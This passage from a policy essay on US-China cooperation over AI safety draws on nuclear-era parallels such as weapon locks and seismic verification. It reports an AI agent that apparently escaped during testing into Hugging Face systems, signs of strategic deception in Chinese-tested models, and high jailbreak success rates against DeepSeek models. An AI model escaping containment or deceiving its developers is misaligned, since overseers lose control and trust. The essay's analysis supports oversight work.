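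MAIM gives rivals a reason to accept some openness, since each would want proof that the other was not about to succeed. Yet the same information could help a saboteur choose a target. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. It argues that countries enter an all-out race because they expect the first to build artificial general intelligence to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If a country could withstand a rival's temporary lead, it would have less reason to panic.

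Their argument supports a broader criticism of the weapon description, that talk of a race helps create one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk could be harmful even if nobody was seriously racing. A government that believes its rival is racing may cut back on safety work to go faster. The rival sees the acceleration and concludes that it was right to hurry.

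Companies can benefit from this belief. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what they told the Trump administration when it asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and used the danger to argue for its preferred policies. It had a commercial interest in those policies, though that does not make the warning false.

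It is hard to measure how much language contributes to the race. The two countries have competed over trade, technology and military power for years, and they would probably compete over AI however people described it. The criticism explains how fast they race and how much risk they accept more convincingly than it explains why they are rivals.

**A shared accident hazard.** Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, compares testing AI models with crash-testing cars. Both need some minimum tests before release. But a car stays much the same after it is sold, while developers update models and users discover previously unknown abilities. Tests for extreme risks are also immature in both countries. Singer would therefore begin official talks with practical questions, such as how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

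The advantage of this description is that neither government wants the accident. An earlier Carnegie Endowment article (2024) pointed out that nobody wants a powerful AI system to lie to its developers, whichever country built it. The Center for American Progress (2026), another US think tank, wanted the US-China dialogue to deal seriously with loss of control because AI was advancing quickly and some systems had already gone rogue. Xiao cites one case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it.

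The two governments may disagree, however, on what counts as a failure. In China, a model that gives a forbidden answer to a political question has failed a safety requirement. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Its main example is a set of standards from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. American officials would be unwise to endorse "AI safety" in general if their Chinese counterparts took it to include censorship. This concern is weaker if the two sides name the failure they mean, because an AI agent that escapes from a test is a problem for both governments.

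One description of AI risk treats AI as a tool for non-state attackers, such as terrorists and criminals, who could target either the United States or China. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that the two countries can work against such attackers without broad trust or a compromise on national interests. He also sees a practical reason to cooperate, because an attacker who cannot get help from one country's models can try the other's, which he calls "safety arbitrage". Stricter safeguards in only one country would then move some of the danger without removing it.

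Chan proposes non-binding guidelines on when models should refuse to help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The governments could also exchange limited information about attempted misuse, such as attackers' prompts and apparent goals. China Daily, a state newspaper, quoted an expert who favoured cooperation on similar shared risks and called it "responsible self-protection".

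Sharing reports of suspicious prompts is difficult because governments also carry out cyberattacks and may use the same techniques as criminals. If one side reported such a prompt, it might expose its own methods or reveal how closely it watches a model's users. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought intellectual property theft was likely.

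The United States and China could agree that terrorists are dangerous and still disagree about who should be able to download a model. Bessent said in May that the two countries would agree on practices to stop non-state actors from getting powerful models. But nearly all Chinese models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its industry.

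**A global public good.** Economists call something a public good if many people can use it at once without using it up and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. A published safety test comes close to this. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, describes a July 2024 report in which the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab and a group of policy advisers called on governments to pay for risk assessment tools and spread them through international networks. The economic argument for this is strong, because a company that develops a test bears the whole cost while its competitors can use the result. Without public money, there will probably be too few tests.

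Chinese officials often mean something broader, that more countries should have access to AI itself. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that technological monopolies and restrictions could make AI an "exclusive game" (Cairns, 2025, *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*). Days earlier, the Trump administration had published a plan for American dominance in AI. According to AI Safety in China, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had already said that AI should not become a "game for the rich".

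American officials may suspect that an appeal to the public good is partly an argument against their export controls. That suspicion is reasonable when the appeal is for access to chips or the best models, but less so when the proposal is to publish a test for dangerous behaviour. Negotiators could avoid some of the dispute by listing exactly what they want to share.

### One word in Chinese, two in English

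English speakers usually use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against an enemy. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either, so readers have to work out the meaning from context. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a white paper by a Chinese think tank uses "security" in a passage on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, fictional rules meant to stop robots from harming people. Most people writing in English would use "safety" there.

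In Sheehan's reading of Chinese policy, the meaning of *anquan* can depend on context. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required *anquan* evaluations to control politically sensitive content and protect certain rights of citizens. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee the *anquan* of AI. The call appeared in the public safety part of their document, after disaster relief, food and drugs, and biological threats. Sheehan concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, since they dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. They did not specify which threats, and official commentaries gave mixed signals.

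Guo and Zhang tried to measure such differences in official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025. They calculated which words tended to appear near "safety" or *anquan*, using a score that is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always appear together. The closest word was "health" in the EU texts, at 0.52, "robustness" in the American texts, at 0.38, and "stability" in the Chinese texts, at 0.24. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name, and that technical adjustments cannot make their policies compatible.

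The data do not support so strong a conclusion. "Testing" came second in the Chinese list at 0.23, almost level with "stability", so *anquan* was about as close to a technical procedure as to social order. The American result is also based on very little text. Guo and Zhang counted overlapping 15-word stretches, and "robustness" appears in only 15 of them, as many as a single use of the word would produce. Their American documents include Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Guo and Zhang also acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

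In English too, technical and policy specialists often use "safety" and "security" interchangeably, according to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025). The International AI Safety Report, for instance, counts protection against malicious use as part of safety. A US-China agreement on "AI safety" would need to list the risks it covered even if both sides negotiated in English.

### New names in London and Washington

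In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a break with regulation and said the centre would also examine foreign AI systems for security flaws.

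The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) acknowledged that a name change may be only a name change, but saw a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus in the British case. The worry was reasonable, since accidents that involve no adversary fit poorly under "security". Yet in July 2025 the British institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. The names are good evidence of the message ministers wanted to send, but budgets and published tests are a better guide to what the staff do.

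An institute's name may still affect cooperation with a rival. A Chinese laboratory might hesitate to discuss a model's failures with a foreign "security" institute, especially one that looks for flaws in Chinese products. The London institute's change from "safety" to "security" would be less noticeable to Chinese speakers, since *anquan* can translate both words.

Another problem is that Washington writes "super intelligence", or SI, where Beijing writes "AI". Researchers such as Hendrycks and colleagues use "superintelligence" for future systems far beyond human ability, while the administration uses its term for today's AI. A literal reader could therefore think that an "SI incident" must involve a superhuman machine, which would exclude every incident so far.

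Because Washington and Beijing use different wording, officials cannot rely on the titles to determine which systems the arrangements cover. The difference does not prove that Washington expects superintelligence soon, or that Beijing rejects the substance of a deal it also announced.

### The 2026 dispute over what the dialogue is for

After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold official talks on AI, American experts disagreed about what the talks should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted AI safety agreements that would probably constrain China's development of AI and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, had crisis management in mind and did not expect arms control. Under his approach, the governments would agree on red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and third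 parties' use of AI.

MacCarthy and Schonander, who report both proposals, think even Triolo's goes too far for the next phase. They want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks. The meetings would at first cover only cyberattacks, the creation of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. They would not require reciprocal concessions. Red lines could come later, once the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

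They offer the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model. Biden and Xi negotiated when and how to announce it, but each already had his own reasons for keeping humans in control. This makes an exchange easier to begin but limits what it can accomplish. If one government sees an advantage in taking a risk, a meeting about best practices gives it no reason to stop. McGuire's plan addresses that case, but he also wants tighter export controls to preserve America's lead. It is hard to see why Beijing would accept limits on its AI while Washington worked to keep it behind.

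The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts a crisis channel and voluntary norms but rejects binding commitments. The institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, worries that finance ministries might negotiate formal commitments to have something to show at the end of a summit. The warning proved relevant to Bessent's role, though the 2026 summits produced nothing that bound American developers.

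Two scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy see most of the room for cooperation in civilian fields. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, argues that nuclear weapons are too sensitive for much openness in the near term. On military AI, he would build on principles the two countries have already agreed on, for instance by asking other nuclear powers to adopt human control, rather than rush into technical cooperation. He sees considerable room for work on loss of control, biosecurity, deepfakes and unemployment. He suggests that rivals who focused on these dangers might come to see each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

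Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising subject for early cooperation. She thinks the effects of AI on children, jobs and education may be the least politically sensitive. These effects could give the two governments an easy subject to agree on, but each can manage them largely by itself, so an agreement might do little to reduce cross-border dangers. Exchanges on how to test frontier models would be more useful but also harder, because they come closer to what the two countries are competing over.

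The Americans and the Tsinghua scholars also disagree about chips. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep export controls out of the talks. Xiao says the governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still met Trump. That suggests the leaders can keep a meeting separate from the chip dispute, but a presidential summit has many purposes, and either side could more easily cancel a technical exchange. Xiao also criticises Beijing for failing to publish clear aims and so letting the United States set much of the agenda.

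### Are security channels the easier place to start?

Many proposals assume that rivals should begin with security channels, because both sides fear war and can agree on a hotline even if they dislike each other. The record of 2024 to 2026 offers some support for this, because the nuclear statement, the incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding all concern security.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren cite a longer-running precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren find that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them.

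Even so, China cancelled meetings under that agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The meetings resumed only in April 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes similar breaks after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001. It also describes a short-lived, unenforceable 2015 agreement in which both governments promised not to steal trade secrets through cyberattacks.

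Such disputes can disrupt civilian cooperation too. When Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings in 2022, it also suspended talks on climate change and joint work against drugs and cross-border crime. Research collaboration depended less on relations between governments. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China became the largest foreign partner of American researchers in 2017 and has remained so, even in years when the two governments had little official contact on AI.

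Security channels therefore seem easier to announce than to use. A leader can promise human control over weapons without revealing how a model works or asking a company for help. Exchanging tests requires more from both sides at first, but they can use the tests even if they never meet again.

A channel for AI incidents also needs some of that technical work, because the officials who use it have to recognise how AI systems fail. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and connecting them more closely with technical experts. Officials would also be more likely to understand a warning if the two countries agreed on how to describe failures.

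## Giving safety techniques to a rival

A country that knows how to prevent a dangerous failure can share the technique with a rival or keep it secret. Sharing it may make the rival stronger, but keeping it secret leaves the rival more likely to have an accident that may harm other countries. The United States faced this choice in the early 1960s over permissive action links (PALs), the code locks on nuclear weapons, and now faces a similar one over methods for testing AI models.

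### What Washington told Moscow about nuclear locks

American officials first wanted permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons, because the United States had placed weapons with allied forces in Europe by 1960. Late that year, Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases with members of Congress and saw a lone American sentry guarding allied aircraft loaded with American bombs. According to the National Security Archive, a US research institute that publishes declassified documents, officials wanted PALs to stop an ally from seizing a weapon or a disturbed person from firing one.

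Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist, describes a permissive action link (PAL) as a combination lock that guards a nuclear weapon against enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops. In the early versions, a switch kept the weapon's arming circuit disconnected until someone entered the right code. The lock did not make the explosion more powerful, but it meant that a thief could not simply set off a stolen weapon.

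President John F. Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links (PALs) for American nuclear weapons in NATO in June 1962. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in general terms to an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. The speech was public, so Soviet officials could read it. American and Soviet scientists also met at the Pugwash conferences, an unofficial forum on nuclear dangers, but it is harder to establish what they told each other about locks.

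Washington had good reasons to want Moscow to know about the locks on American nuclear weapons. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could start a nuclear war, so locks on Soviet weapons would protect Americans too. Moscow also feared that West Germany might gain control of American nuclear weapons, and the American locks were evidence that Washington meant to prevent this.

Accounts differ on how much the Soviet Union received. Bucknall and colleagues write of "basic designs", while the political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes general concepts in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Ding's description fits the public record better. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* dates from March 1963, three months after McNaughton's speech, so American engineers were still developing the locks when he spoke. A speech could explain that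 a code should control the arming circuit, but Soviet engineers would have had to design the circuit themselves.

Sharing only the idea also benefited the Soviet side, because Soviet engineers who built their own lock did not need to trust American hardware. A government that installs a rival's device in its weapons has to wonder whether the device contains a hidden means of disabling them. The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its weapons, but it had its own reasons to keep control over its officers, so the American disclosure may have made little difference.

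### Who received help and who did not

Ding also studied cases in which Washington withheld such help, including China in the 1990s. He explains the difference partly by the complexity of the technology. Officials can convey a simple idea in a speech or a conversation, but a complicated safety system requires a longer exchange, because the recipient needs practical know-how and the giver must work out which details it can safely leave out. Experts who have dealt with each other for years can do this better than strangers.

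China first asked for help with PALs in 1982, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recounts that Agnew visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen after leaving the laboratory, and brought the request back to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

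The legal objection seems weak. The treaty bans assistance to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to countries that do not have them, and China counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition. American secrecy laws were probably a more serious obstacle, since explaining a lock in detail could reveal how the weapon worked.

The subject came up again in 1994, when Hecker and his colleagues told the Energy Department that Chinese designers had concentrated on making their weapons reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked "one-point safety", a property that prevents an accidental detonation of the conventional explosive at any single point from causing a significant nuclear explosion. They also appeared to lack insensitive explosives, which are much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash.

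Chinese scientists wanted to work with the Americans on these problems. Hecker recommended weapons safety as one of the first subjects, along with basic research, which he considered the best way to build trust. The State Department limited the programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and tracking nuclear material. Officials from six parts of the US government supervised it. Many in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to Pakistan's and North Korea's missile and nuclear programmes.

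The programme did achieve something within these limits. In June 1998 American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a system for protecting nuclear material. The programme collapsed after the Cox Report of 1999, in which a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that China had stolen information on America's most advanced warheads.

Hecker's account complicates Ding's explanation, because American and Chinese experts had long been in contact. Chinese delegations had visited Los Alamos since 1978. In 1990 the Chinese gave five American visitors extraordinary access to their weapons sites, although they knew that three of them worked on foreign intelligence. The experts had the relationships they needed, but Washington kept them away from weapons safety. After the espionage allegations, those relationships also looked like a way for secrets to leak. Contact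 between experts seems to make sharing possible without making a government willing to share.

Hecker championed the programme himself, which may colour his criticism of the bureaucracy. His account also gives a reason for caution, because American help with the "safety" of Chinese weapons could easily have contributed to their power. When he visited China in October 1994, his hosts said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer, and they carried out a test that same week. Hecker now cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard University, who found that the test demonstrated principles for a more advanced warhead, which later enabled China to put several warheads on one missile. China also used its tests to improve safety, and in July 1996 it claimed to have demonstrated a device with insensitive explosives.

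The United States was more generous to Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Los Alamos and two other American laboratories worked directly with Russian weapons institutes to protect nuclear material, and Congress funded a larger programme to secure weapons and facilities. The help was urgent because Russia's economic and political turmoil had made theft more likely, and American officials then had less reason to fear a stronger Russia.

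The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, but had decided against sharing permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. Pakistani officials also feared that American technology might contain a secret "kill switch".

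### When sharing is worth the cost

A government that cares only about its own country can still have a reason to help a rival. It should share a safety technique if the harm it expects to avoid at home is greater than the cost of making the rival more capable:

*p* × *r* × *H* > *k* × *g*

On the left, *H* is the harm the sharer would suffer from a serious accident in the rival's country, *p* is the chance of such an accident over a given period, and *r* is the fraction by which the technique reduces that chance. On the right, *g* is the rival's capability gain in per cent, and *k* is the sharer's loss from each per cent of that gain. The gain is a capability spillover, an increase in a model's power that comes with a safety technique.

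The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Mild rivalry | Intense rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the sharer from an accident | 100 units | 100 units |
| Chance of an accident | 2% | 2% |
| Reduction in that chance | A quarter | A quarter |
| **Expected harm avoided** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| Rival's capability gain | 2% | 2% |
| Cost of each per cent | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Cost of the rival's gain** | **0.4** | **1.0** |
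| **Decision** | **Share** | **Withhold** |

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Both columns of the table fit that description, but sharing is the better choice in only one of them. A 25 per cent reduction in risk is worth a lot to the country sharing the technique if the danger is large and likely to cross borders, but little if an accident would mostly hurt the rival's own citizens.

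The two columns differ only in *k*, which represents concern about relative gains, a state's fear that a rival will benefit more from cooperation than it will. The political scientist Joseph Grieco used a similar coefficient in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). He argued that a state will be more sensitive to a partner's gains if the partner is a long-standing adversary or the subject is security, and both conditions hold for the United States and China on AI. Some gains still matter more than others. A 2 per cent improvement in a customer service model is less worrying than the same improvement in a model that finds flaws in military networks.

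The result is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated chance of an accident. Sharing stops being worthwhile in the mild case if that chance is below 1.6 per cent, and becomes worthwhile in the intense case if it is above 4 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented AI accident that precisely, so two officials could agree on every principle and still reach opposite decisions.

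A rival may also take the capability gain and ignore the safety benefit. Suppose it is certain to gain the extra capability, but there is only an even chance that it will use the technique to make its models safer. The expected benefit in the example then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while the harm stays at 0.4. Techniques that are useful only for preventing accidents are therefore safer to share.

A common argument for sharing is that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most techniques anyway. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the US think tank RAND, accepts that this is partly true but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress becomes much faster. The argument also limits the benefit of sharing, not just the risk. If China would find a technique in a year without help, sharing it now brings the safety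 benefit forward by only a year. The case for sharing is stronger if the most dangerous models are likely to appear within that year.

The inequality leaves out how sharing affects the sharer's own behaviour. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will probably assume the worst, and may conclude that they must forgo precautions of their own. An exchange would reduce the pressure to do so if it showed that the rival was careful, but could increase it if it showed that the rival was doing very little.

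### Could a safer rival take more risks?

If a technique makes a system more reliable, its owner may use it more often or for more dangerous tasks. RAND compares safety techniques to "seatbelts and brakes", which could also help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". A Chinese military that does not trust an AI system might keep it away from weapons. If American help made the system somewhat more reliable, the military might deploy it even though it could still fail and start a crisis.

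RAND reports that American policymakers feared permissive action links (PALs) would give Pakistan's leaders enough control over their nuclear weapons to keep the weapons readier for launch, which could increase the overall danger.

The early history of PALs in NATO offers some support for the objection. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to allies in Europe over security concerns, then allowed it again once plans for the locks were under way. The locks made each weapon harder to misuse but also made it acceptable to put weapons in more places.

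In the invented example, the technique reduces the chance of an accident in each use of the system by a quarter. If the rival then uses the system a third more often, the total risk returns to 2 per cent, which cancels the benefit. If the rival uses it 50 per cent more often, sharing the technique has raised the total risk to 2.25 per cent.

The objection is most convincing where unreliability keeps a rival from using AI, as it may in weapons or power grids. It is less convincing for products that companies would release anyway. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) cites US government tests of R1-0528, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. Standard methods of getting round safeguards drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per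 cent for comparable American ones. The tests came from a government that competes with China and are weak evidence about later models. But DeepSeek had already released R1-0528, so poor safeguards had not kept it off the market.

### "AI safety in parallel"

Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", the United States and China would each reduce the risks of their own models, whatever the other did, because they considered it necessary for their national security. Most of the important decisions would therefore be domestic, and a binding agreement would be welcome but not necessary. The two governments would exchange information about new threats and about good ways to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities, while non-governmental experts would discuss less sensitive subjects.

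He does not expect either side to give up anything in exchange for what it learns. He thinks American negotiators should walk away if Chinese officials offer more safety work only in return for looser export controls on chips. Making advanced AI safe requires continuous effort, and a government that did it reluctantly as a favour to a rival would probably do it badly. McNaughton followed the same logic in his speech, giving the Soviet Union an idea that was useful only if Soviet leaders wanted control over their own weapons.

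The approach does not depend on trusting the other side's promises. If Chinese officials say they take a danger very seriously, their American counterparts can ask how China tests for it. Vague answers would suggest that the Chinese officials had not thought much about it, while detailed answers would show that they understood the problem. Understanding a risk does not guarantee action, as Sheehan admits, but it is still useful evidence for American officials trying to predict what China will do.

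China's response to a gene-editing scandal shows how a country can tighten its rules without a treaty or bargain. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had secretly edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, Beijing punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that pass to children, and required central government approval for human gene-editing research. Knight and Singer use the case to argue that rivals benefit from a shared view of a risk. They acknowledge that China's rules may match Western ones only on paper. The government would also have had domestic reasons to act after such an embarrassment.

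In an exchange on AI, China could also help the United States. American researchers have worked on the safety of frontier AI for longer, but China has more experience regulating AI. Its regulators require companies to register and test models, and have written rules on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots. RAND notes that all three of the Chinese AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still discussing. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from how this system works without copying its censorship.

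Chinese laboratories also test for some of the dangers that worry American developers. Knight and Singer report that in July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 large language models in seven areas of risk. The lab found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and signs that several would engage in strategic deception. American officials might therefore learn about testing from their Chinese counterparts.

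The parallel approach works only if each government already wants to be careful. If one government believed that skipping a test would give it a decisive lead, discussing how to run the test would not stop it. Sheehan concedes that the approach may prove insufficient as the technology advances.

### Principles, test designs and test content

Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices close to what Sheehan proposed. The Straits Times reported that Bessent spoke of "best practices" and hoped the dialogue would prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems. "Best practices" can mean anything from a general principle to a detailed laboratory procedure, so how much each side reveals depends on which of these the officials discuss.

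The table uses the example of testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Level of detail | What one side would tell the other | What this would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Developers should check before release whether a model helps novices make a pathogen | Which dangers it takes seriously |
| Test design | How to compare people who use the model with people who have only published literature, and how to do so safely | How skilled its testers are and what facilities they need |
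| Test content | The exact questions, the prompts that get round safeguards, and the level of knowledge it considers dangerous | Weapons knowledge, weaknesses in its models and material for training a more dangerous one |

Both governments would give up almost nothing by exchanging principles, but they would learn little that isn't already public. China's AI safety framework of September 2025, for example, warns that AI could make it easier to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. An official could learn more by asking how China designs tests for such risks.

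Knight and Singer want the two countries to concentrate on how to run tests. One of their examples is a wet-lab proxy study, in which people attempt a laboratory task with help from an AI model, using a harmless substitute for the dangerous organism or chemical. The researchers measure whether the model makes participants faster or more accurate than they would be with published literature alone, since participants might have succeeded without the model.

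A Chinese laboratory that learned this design from an American one could run a more reliable study without learning how to make a weapon. The Americans would give away some information, such as how many participants they needed or how secure their laboratories are. But they could follow Knight and Singer's recommendation and withhold the methods their experts use to get the most help out of a model.

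The content of a test is much more sensitive. For example, an evaluation that asks a model to break into a simulated computer network includes networks with hidden flaws and a program that scores each attempt. A developer could use these to train a model to hack, by having it attempt the same tasks thousands of times and adjusting it to repeat whatever scored well. RAND also identifies this danger.

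Sharing a test's exact questions can also make the test less useful, because a developer who knows them can train a model to answer them safely without making it safer in general. Even allies therefore have a reason to keep some questions secret, although both sides would need some common questions to compare results.

RAND prefers to avoid most technical subjects. It suggests discussing rules for managing risk, ways of reporting incidents, and "red lines", the thresholds at which a model's abilities or behaviour become especially worrying. This is safer for a leading country, though RAND acknowledges that even these exchanges may encourage faster deployment. It is also less useful, because laboratories can agree on a red line without learning how to test whether a model has crossed it. Test design seems a better place for Bessent's exchange to start, since sharing it gives testers something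 they can use while holding back the most dangerous details.

### How far AI safety resembles a lock

An early permissive action link (PAL) was easy to separate from the weapon it protected. Many AI safety techniques are harder to separate from the model because developers apply them during training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good example of a safety technique with other uses. People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the original model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also teaches the model to follow instructions, which makes it more useful. RAND points out that developers can use the same method to instil American values or Chinese Communist Party ideology.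 A country that shared an improved version would give its rival a better way to train models for almost any purpose.

The main safety purpose of research into how models work internally is to provide evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. RAND reports that, in a few cases, discoveries from this research have also inspired more efficient designs. Greater efficiency would be especially valuable to Chinese developers because American export controls restrict their access to advanced chips.

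Other AI safeguards are outside the model, more like locks. A company can filter out dangerous questions or answers, or limit which tools the model may operate. Knight and Singer favour cooperation on these external safeguards but would rule out cooperation on anything that requires access to a model's inner workings. A developer could explain the general design of a filter without revealing how it trained the model.

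But an external safeguard protects only the service it is attached to. Many Chinese models have open weights, which anyone can download and run without the company's filter. A better American filter design could make such a model safer on its developer's website but would do little about copies that criminals run on their own computers. Techniques that change the model itself would remain in downloaded copies, although users may be able to undo them. These are often the techniques a leading country would least like to share.

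A test is easier to separate from a model than a training method is, because a laboratory can test a finished model without changing how it works. But the test's questions may reveal how to make a weapon or attack a network, so officials can discuss a test's design more freely than its questions.

PALs became harder to share as they improved. Engineers built later versions deep into the weapon so that a thief could not bypass them, and fully explaining one would reveal much more about the warhead. The comparison with AI therefore works best for the simple idea that McNaughton described in 1962. AI developers already publish many ideas of this kind in scientific papers, where rivals can read them without any official exchange. The governments' planned exchange would help most with unpublished knowledge that a written description cannot fully convey, such as how to run a difficult test safely.

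## Joint research and joint testing

People share that kind of know-how most easily when they work side by side. In the late 1980s American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites, and their work helped bring a stalled treaty into force. American and Chinese researchers often publish on AI safety together, but as of early December 2026 their governments do not appear to have jointly tested any models.

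### Instruments near the Soviet test site

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By 1986 neither had ratified it. The Reagan administration said it could not check Soviet compliance well enough and accused the Soviet Union of probable violations.

Part of the disagreement was about geology. An underground explosion shakes the ground like an earthquake, and seismologists estimate its size from the strength of the signal:

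*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

Here *m* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* depends on how well the ground carries the waves. The ground carries them better at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, than at the American site in Nevada, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. Suppose *b* is 0.8 and American analysts use a value of *a* from Nevada that is 0.3 too low for Kazakhstan. They will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4. They would mistake a legal test of 100 kilotons for an illegal one of nearly 240.

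Instruments close to the site could reduce this error. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. According to its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), its scientists were running seismometers at three places around the Soviet site by late summer. The Soviets were also building permanent stations with 300-foot boreholes for more sensitive instruments, which would detect an explosion of only a few tons on the test site. The group expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year.

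The Los Angeles Times' *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification* (1986) described the Soviet approval as unprecedented, but Moscow revealed less than that suggests. The Soviet Union had temporarily stopped testing, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* reported, so at first the Americans had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions in the region to test how well the stations worked. A chemical explosion of known size helps seismologists learn how the ground carries waves but reveals nothing about warheads.

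The stations were also useful for ordinary earthquake science. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987) explains that they met the specifications of a proposed global network and that Soviet and American staff would run them together.

From the start, the project's founders wanted to show that difficulties with verification were no reason to refuse a nuclear test ban, which the Reagan administration opposed. On 8 August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest American tests. The Natural Resources Defense Council believed its project had influenced the vote, though it had an obvious interest in thinking so. Negotiators from the two houses of Congress later dropped the measure.

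The administration also used the project for its own purposes. It told Soviet seismologists that they could visit the proposed Nevada sites only if they watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method for measuring yields. The Soviets did not accept this condition. The Americans planned to build the Nevada stations anyway and send the data by microwave link to a laboratory in California.

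### The Joint Verification Experiment

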